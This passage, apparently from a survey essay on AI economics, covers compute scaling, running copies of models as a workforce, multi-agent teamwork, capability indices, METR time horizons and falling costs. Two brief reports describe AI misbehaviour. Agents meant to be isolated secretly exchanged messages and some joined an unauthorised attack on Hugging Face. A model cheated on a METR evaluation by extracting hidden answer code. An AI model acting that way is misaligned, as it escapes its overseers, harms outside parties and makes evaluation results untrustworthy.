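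The argument starts from two assumptions about output f, which depends on training compute T and inference compute I. The first is that twice the inference compute gives twice the output, because it runs twice as many copies. The second is that a developer can cut training compute by a factor x and make up for it by raising inference compute by a factor x^c, so that

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Setting x = T makes the right-hand side f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, output is then proportional to the inference term, I × T^c. If c is 1 and a developer doubles both kinds of compute, output rises fourfold, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much.

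Epoch AI's earlier research suggested that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Ord estimates that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute is worth 100 times more inference compute, though Epoch AI disputes this. His estimate would make c 0.5, in which case doubling both kinds of compute would raise output 2.8-fold. Any value of c above zero gives increasing returns.

Epoch AI expects increasing returns for only a limited number of doublings. The trade usually works over only a few factors of ten, every task needs some minimum amount of compute whatever the model, and more training eventually stops making a model noticeably better at a given task. Epoch AI also sketches an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them to make more. Growth there keeps accelerating because each larger stock of chips also trains better models. The sketch assumes that chips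 never wear out and that output always rises in proportion to the number of AI copies.

### From one training run to a workforce

If a developer used a model's training compute to run copies of it, they could generate roughly three times as many tokens as the model read in training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, while generating one token takes only about 2 × N, because it needs no backward calculation. The training compute could therefore generate 6ND/2N = 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the same compute could generate about 4.2 trillion.

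To convert this into years of work, suppose a person at work thinks at about the speed of speech, 150 words or 200 tokens a minute, for 2,000 hours a year. That is 24 million tokens a year, so 4.2 trillion tokens equal 175,000 worker-years. If training took three months, the same chips could then supply the output of 700,000 full-time workers, or 7 million for a model trained on 14 trillion tokens.

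The estimate is only a hundredth as large if a skilled person's day of work takes a model 10 million tokens, the limit that McFadyen and colleagues set for a FrontierMath problem. At that rate, 4.2 trillion tokens cover 420,000 days, or about 1,700 worker-years of 250 days each. This figure may be too low, because much of a long run consists of text that the model rereads, for which chips can reuse some earlier calculations.

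Both estimates leave out the quality of the work, which matters most. Chinchilla could not have done most people's jobs at any speed. Chips also tend to run less efficiently when generating text one token at a time than when training, and long contexts add computation that the simple rule omits. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect on the estimate, because it adds training compute without adding new text. If agents keep using more tokens per task, the estimated workforce shrinks accordingly. The estimates also ignore the time that workers of any kind spend waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people.

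The ability to copy a trained worker is one of six advantages over biological intelligence that Genewein and colleagues expect to grow as compute does:

- AI systems can take in and produce information faster. Current models can read several books in seconds.
- More compute speeds up their internal processing, either by running each step faster or by running more steps in parallel.
- They can have a much larger working memory and memorise far more.
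- They can move to a different computer, perhaps even while running.
- Developers can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, and can pause, restore or multiply it as they need.
- Copies can share what they experience in full detail. Identical copies can even pool the adjustments to their parameters that each has learned from its own work.

A company needs only more chips to run another copy of a model, while a hospital that wants another surgeon must wait years for one to train. But each copy also has every flaw of the original. Genewein and colleagues also point out that running more copies of a model doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might be far more capable collectively.

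### Why a million copies do less than a million times the work

If a million customers have separate questions, a million copies of a model can do roughly a million times the work of one, but how much agents gain by working together on a shared project is disputed. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that human-level AI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains.

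One obstacle is duplicated work. If a thousand copies each choose at random among a thousand equally useful subtasks, they cover only about 632 of them. If the project has no other useful subtasks, even a million copies can't work on more than a thousand different ones at once.

Copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so one copy is a poor check on another. Communication can make this worse. *AgentFugue* (2026), a study of agents that share notes while solving a problem, warns that a false conclusion can spread through the whole team. Agents that keep reading the same prominent notes may also settle on one approach too early.

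Coordinating agents takes extra compute, because they have to divide the work, read one another's messages and combine the results. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 200 tasks that involved rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy the agents could run but not read. Teams did better but cost three to seven times as much. Most of the useful teamwork happened before any coding, when workers explored how the program behaved. A lead agent that delegated only this exploration did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost.

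Extra explorers kept helping as the team grew, but beyond four workers, extra programmers and checkers added little. The programmers split the code into more files, which the lead agent had to fit together, and the checkers found little new. On a smaller set of tasks where the structure of the program was already laid out, delegating the programming worked best instead. So the best role for another copy depends on which part of the task is the bottleneck.

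Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for building software with GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in scores was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning.

Developers can train models to work together. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to act as a chief executive with up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, which communicate through a message board. With all eight specialists, it scored 39.0% on a test of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the model working alone.

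Most of the team's gain came from the extra tokens. When Zarov and colleagues gave a single agent as many tokens as a team, it achieved about four fifths of the team's average gain across the benchmarks. The team's clearer benefit was speed, with similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Two other models without this training did worse in the same team set-up than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

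The largest successes so far come from mathematics. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A formal proof suits a large team because it divides into many smaller statements, and a computer can check each one before anyone builds on it.

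A smaller experiment on programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness shows the same advantage. In *WybeCoder* (2026), after an agent working step by step had made about 22 calls to the model, running a second independent copy was a better use of further compute than continuing. For a team that divided the problem into subgoals, this was true only after around 1,200 calls.

### Competence and coordination

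Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a theory of when more copies help. These Google DeepMind researchers separate competence, which is how well agents perform individual tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their worked example, the output per worker of a firm with m workers is

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1), with φ = 1.75

L is the firm's competence and y its average coordination. The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The last term combines what workers gain from their colleagues' work with the attention they lose by having more colleagues. If y is below 1, the losses eventually outweigh the gains, and output per worker peaks when the firm has φ/(1−y) − 1 workers.

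The average human in the example has a coordination (y) of about 0.78, which gives a best team size of about seven. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Greater competence raises output at every size but leaves the best size unchanged. According to the formula, a million copies with a coordination of 0.78 in one organisation would each produce about 9% of what they would in teams of seven. If coordination is above 1, output per worker keeps rising with size. At 1.05, each of the million would produce more than twice as much as in a team of seven.

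Two thresholds follow from this. AI passes the competence threshold when it is better than every human at every task, and the coordination threshold when y exceeds 1. Imas and colleagues use them to distinguish four kinds of advanced AI:

| Kind of AI | Competence | Coordination | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) | At least that of an average human | At least that of an average human, but below 1 | AI firms of about seven copies compete with human firms |
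| Supercompetent AI | Above every human at every task | At most 1 | Each copy produces more, but the best size stays about seven |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies any very large market |
| Artificial superintelligence | Above every human at every task | Above 1 | As for supercooperative AI, with more output per copy |

Competence also depends on how workers' skills fit together. In the example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, so a low score in either lowers it sharply. A firm of coders alone has a competence of 1.8, but an equal mix of coders and writers has 5. Copies of a single model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so they can't complement one another in this way. A team of people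 can therefore outperform copies of a model that is more competent than any one of them.

Under the theory, better benchmark scores might change the economy less than expected, because most benchmarks test one agent at a time. Imas argues that researchers should track coordination much more closely. But the formula is an illustration, and the researchers stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured y for a real AI system. A single value may also be too simple, since coding experiments by Samway and colleagues suggest that the gain from extra agents depends heavily on the task. Even with excellent coordination, many weaker researchers might not be able to replace a better one.

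AI could coordinate better than people, because copies of a model can pass on their complete working notes without summarising them and have no careers to protect. Current systems are still far from this. Imas and colleagues cite one study in which teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because of conflicting aims, information lost between agents and faulty checking. They also cite an interview with Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

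Better communication can also help agents do the wrong thing together. Imas and colleagues recount that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages. The agents came to share false beliefs about how the software was grading them, and around 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

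## How much of the progress was bought with computation, and how it is measured

Between 2022 and 2025, AI developers greatly increased their training compute and found better ways to use it. A company with enough money could expect to repeat the progress if most of it came from compute, but if better methods contributed more, money would help only as long as researchers kept having good ideas.

### Dividing the credit

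Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much each contributed. The three MIT researchers gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they recorded the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted this formula:

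ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This form makes the link between compute and scores S-shaped. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry, and the developer term captures a company's own techniques. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

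Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times.

Shared methods were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, meaning that a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. But the compute behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from training compute. They also broke down two changes over the period, in log-odds:

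| Source of the change | Best model: from Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest major-developer model above 15%: from Flan UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 scored worse than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where better methods alone let major developers reach a score of 15% with a fiftieth of the compute. Some of that reduction may come from how compute is counted, since a small model that learned from a larger one benefits from the larger model's compute, which is not included in the small model's total.

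Compute also explains much less of the difference between ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% is specific to individual models. Even among models from the same developer, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

The frontier result depends heavily on the slope of 0.79. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula only to the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, raising a model from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times the compute. The 5,000-fold increase would then explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 gained between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and shared methods would be equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. Sixty-one models are too few to settle the question, but compute's share of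 the frontier gain could well be closer to two thirds than to all of it.

The compute figures for large proprietary models are also outside estimates, because their developers don't publish them. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated amount, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute was estimated this way, and compute was still the main driver.

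The data are a poor guide to models released since March 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten of them as a check, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Using MMLU-Pro also makes compute look more important, since the test covers a lot of knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues found that better methods raised the best scores at a given size much more in mathematics. When Mertens and colleagues switched to a mathematics test, shared methods had the same effect as 11 times the compute, and the 41-fold spread grew to 186-fold, but compute still contributed most at the frontier.

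### Methods that need scale

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern model, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped.

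Most of the missing gains appeared when the researchers compared designs at different scales. Today's language models are transformers, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend continues up to the compute budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage there is 352-fold. Switching from the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla balance between model size and text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. At a tiny budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

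So a developer with a small budget would have gained little from the ideas that helped the largest companies most. Limits on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that works only at large scale looks unpromising in a small experiment.

The 3,360 figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. It is also lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data might explain part of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with data. Their study covers progress only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major use of compute.

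They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model is a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, and it needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any scale. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models without any new ideas. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays the same.

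Researchers usually can't observe progress in methods directly, so they take the total gain in capability, subtract what extra compute should have produced, and credit the rest to methods. The subtraction is valid only if a better method multiplies capability by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where this assumption fails because better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the methods became.

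The same paper offers another explanation for the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because compute was growing. If it had stayed flat, they might have found methods that work well with little compute. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so there is no recent period of flat compute to compare with.

### Scores and indices

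Estimating how much capability compute adds requires a way to measure capability. The simplest measure is a benchmark score, but a score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of reasoning puzzles by changing only the software around it. Scores also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use, and a test can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100%.

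Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, avoids that ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If s is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, one exactly at that level scores 50%, and one a unit below scores 27%. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and values of s that best fit all the scores together.

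The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and, after changing the scale, gave it 150. GPT-6 Astra's value of 166 therefore doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch AI also estimates all the values together, so a model's value can shift as new results come in. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166.

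Differences on the index are also less reliable than they look. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that they depend on assuming the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, when other curves can fit the data just as well. Test designers also choose tasks that current models can't quite do. If new benchmarks became only slightly harder while separating models over a narrower range, the index might keep rising steadily even as real progress slowed.

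A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Lee calculated separate indices by subject, and GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

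### Counting in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

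In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

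Progress has been weaker on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that progress was accelerating mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

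The horizon of any one model is very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR (2026) treated cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success, though METR considered the higher figure far beyond what its tasks could reliably measure.

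Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about those times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, whereas a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more: when METR (2026) introduced an earlier set of new tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

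Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

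Real projects are also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at an 80% success rate with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based horizons, which Naam extrapolated from ECI scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

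The ECI rises in a fairly straight line, while time horizons curve sharply upwards. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* treats these as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical scales. If hours of time horizon were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Neither chart can show whether intelligence itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

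### IQ points

Some people also try to express AI progress in IQ points. On a typical question in a human IQ test, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI models typically go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with about ten times more effective compute. If the two rises are equivalent, each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so AI would gain about 50 points a year, and going from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases.

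The main objection is that test designers largely determine how quickly scores on a benchmark rise from 10% to 90%. They choose questions just beyond the reach of current models. Even if AI improves at the same speed, a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty takes much longer to master than one whose questions are similarly hard.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues shows how much this matters. Going from 10% to 90% adds 4.4 to the log-odds. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so the change takes about 5.6 such increases. By the same reasoning, a tenfold increase in compute would be worth only about 9 IQ points. Giving models actual IQ tests produces yet another answer. On tests kept offline so that models couldn't learn the answers, the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year.

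The comparison with people is shaky too. Two people 50 IQ points apart don't have brains that differ tenfold in computing power, so something other than computing power must explain most of the IQ difference.

### What more intelligence is worth

Altman's third observation, that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, can be tested without settling on a unit. Suppose that intelligence is k × ln(C), where C is spending on compute at a constant price, and that value is e^(a × intelligence). Then

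value = e^(a × k × ln(C)) = C^(ak)

If ak is 0.5, ten times the spending gives 3.2 times the value, so returns diminish. The same increase in spending gives ten times the value if ak is 1, and 32 times if ak is 1.5. The choice of unit for intelligence doesn't affect ak, because halving the unit doubles k and halves a. If value grows exponentially with intelligence, a stays constant, but if value grows super-exponentially, a rises with intelligence and ak can eventually pass 1.

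Time horizons give a rough estimate of ak if a model's value is proportional to the length of the tasks it can do. The horizon and effective compute both grow about tenfold a year, which makes ak about 1. Physical compute has grown only about fourfold a year, which would make ak about 1.6, but that figure also attributes the gains from better methods to compute. Either figure could be much too high for ordinary work. Naam reports that the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Ten one-hour tasks may also be worth as much as one ten-hour task, in which case a longer horizon adds less value than the estimate assumes.

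Prices are a more direct clue to a, since they show what customers will pay for a better model. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol and scores about 5 points higher on Artificial Analysis' own index. If the models' value differed by the same factor as their prices, each point would multiply value by about 1.32. For ak to exceed 1, ten times the compute would have to add more than 8.3 points. OpenAI doesn't publish the compute behind either model, so outsiders can't check whether it does. List prices also reflect running costs and competition, and many customers choose the cheaper model.

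The value of a better model also varies widely between kinds of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a more expensive successor. They built their benchmark around fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Once a model can reliably sort a company's invoices, a smarter one adds almost nothing, so *a* is close to zero for that task. In drug discovery, a model that solves a problem no earlier model could may be worth many times more than one that almost solves it.

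Competition can also make a small advantage very valuable to whoever has it. The best footballers can earn many times more over their lifetimes than typical professionals, though they don't run ten times faster. A trading firm with a slightly better model than its rivals might profit in the same way, but much of that profit would come at its rivals' expense. In such fields, a can be high for the buyer and much lower for society.

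## What a given capability costs, and what limits the supply of computation

The fixed-capability price, which is the cost of a stated level of performance from any model that can supply it, has fallen manyfold since 2023, while the cost of getting the best result available at a given moment has often risen. Both trends result from better technology, because developers have spent much of the saving on larger models that reason for longer.

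### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price per token is a poor measure of this, since one model may need ten times as many tokens as another to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always from the cheapest supplier, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They then fitted this formula:

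ln(cost of the benchmark) = constant + b × ln(y / (1 − y)) + d × time

Here y is the share of questions the model got right, so d is the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main analysis left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year. On practice papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold a year. For real software problems, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but the data were too sparse to rule out a price increase.

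To separate the causes, the researchers repeated the analysis with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Rival suppliers can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If overall prices fell faster than the prices of these models, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper chips and attributed the remaining decline to better methods.

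| Source of the yearly fall in price | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Methods" covers everything except chips and margins, including better training data and small models that learned from larger ones. The 90% confidence interval for methods on the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gain from chips at about 1.3-fold, which would raise the estimate for methods slightly, to 3.5. The estimate for competition is the least certain, because a company with secret techniques could also cut its prices faster than suppliers of open-weight models.

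Epoch AI estimates a larger overall fall. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an extreme example from the GPQA Diamond test. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question.

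The price of a new capability falls fastest just after it appears. Roodman and Bye report a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, so part of the early fall may come from a shrinking mark-up rather than cheaper computation. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast between strong and weak models, with prices falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The 13-fold average therefore overstates how fast the price of an old, already cheap capability will fall.

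Companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, falls 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. For versions that stay on sale, it falls only 14%. Weighted by use, these versions' prices rise, because two popular models became more expensive after launching at low prices. The average price buyers pay per token falls 17% a year, so they have taken most of the gain as better models rather than lower prices.

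Customers may not be paying less for finished work either. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found no clear decline in the price per completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens as tokens became cheaper. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the cheapest models at each score, since many customers don't use those models. Zhu also found that the measured fall in quality-adjusted prices depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Removing benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data greatly changed the measured rate of decline, though it barely changed the ranking of the models.

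### The cost of the best available result

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a test run rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year for the models that set records on the same three benchmarks. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, a record-setting run costs ten times as much.

Higher spending explains some of the progress in scores, but the share varies by subject. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models at equal cost, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast as they did when cost was ignored. Scores in competition mathematics improved about 85% as fast, and a ten-cent model could match a one-dollar model from three months earlier. The researchers suggest that mathematics benefited more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making each token more expensive.

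If an AI agent can handle tasks three times as long as before and each costs three times as much, its cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated this hourly cost from a METR chart of time horizons against spending. Each model's hourly cost was lowest at a certain level of spending, after which each further dollar achieved less. The lowest cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

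The models cost far more per hour near the limits of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The o3 model cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially.

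The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Ord had only a few models to compare. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of an older model, so he thought those estimates might be several times too high. His method can also overstate costs, because it divides the maximum budget for a task by the time horizon. Suppose a budget of $40 per task lets a model complete a few eight-hour tasks, and these successes raise its estimated horizon to two hours. The method gives a cost of $20 an hour, even though the eight-hour tasks cost at most $5 an hour and many two-hour tasks may have used only a fraction of the budget.

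A high initial cost may not matter for long either. In its reply to Ord's essay on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI stressed how quickly the cost of a given capability falls. If a task costs $350 an hour when an agent first manages it, the price would fall below the engineer's $120 in about eight months at a fivefold annual decline, five months at 13-fold, and two years at 1.7-fold, the slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found.

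Total spending can grow even as each unit of work gets cheaper. Edelman and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't continue for long. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares cheaper AI to James Watt's steam engine and argues that each tenfold fall in cost expands use more than tenfold. If so, total spending rises with every price cut.

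### How effective compute grows tenfold a year

The estimate by Genewein and colleagues that effective compute grows about tenfold a year combines three growth rates:

1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (investment in chips) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 11.25

They round the product down to 10. Better chips and higher investment together increase compute 3.75-fold a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs over the past decade. Algorithmic efficiency therefore matters almost as much as the extra hardware. It is harder to measure, and Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of sixfold a year.

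Effective compute would grow 22.5-fold a year with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, and 7.5-fold with a twofold gain. Over ten years, it would multiply by about 33 trillion at the higher rate and 560 million at the lower, compared with 10 billion at tenfold annual growth. The factors may also affect one another. The earlier comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests that some methods help much more at large scale, so slower growth in investment could also reduce the gains from better methods.

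### A billion-dollar workload

The cost of a fixed piece of work falls as chips get cheaper and methods improve, by factors of 1.5 and 3 a year, or 4.5 combined. More investment doesn't lower this cost, because buying more chips doesn't reduce the number of operations the work needs. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that costs fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $244,000 in six years ($1 billion ÷ 4⁶).

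The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis for the rate | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Weakest models in the study by Gundlach and colleagues | $41 million | $14 million | $5 million |
| 3-fold | Better methods alone | $1.4 million | $152,000 | $17,000 |
| 4-fold | Assumption of Genewein and colleagues | $244,000 | $15,000 | $950 |
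| 5-fold | Lower end of the price falls that Gundlach and colleagues report | $64,000 | $2,600 | $100 |

At fourfold, projects that only the largest companies can now afford would become ordinary purchases. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a project in which AI found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. They use the term Cognitive Industrialization for the prospect that the mental work today's AI can do becomes a commodity that many interchangeable suppliers sell.

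The most obvious risk to the forecast is that methods will improve more slowly. Early versions of any technology leave a lot of waste to remove, and an old capability may already use close to the least computation it needs. Genewein and colleagues also point out that useful work may keep moving to larger models. In computer security, for instance, cheaper AI helps attackers too, so a defender may have to keep buying the newest and most expensive system. A company could also use its extra compute for research or simulations, leaving less to serve customers.

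### The floor under the price

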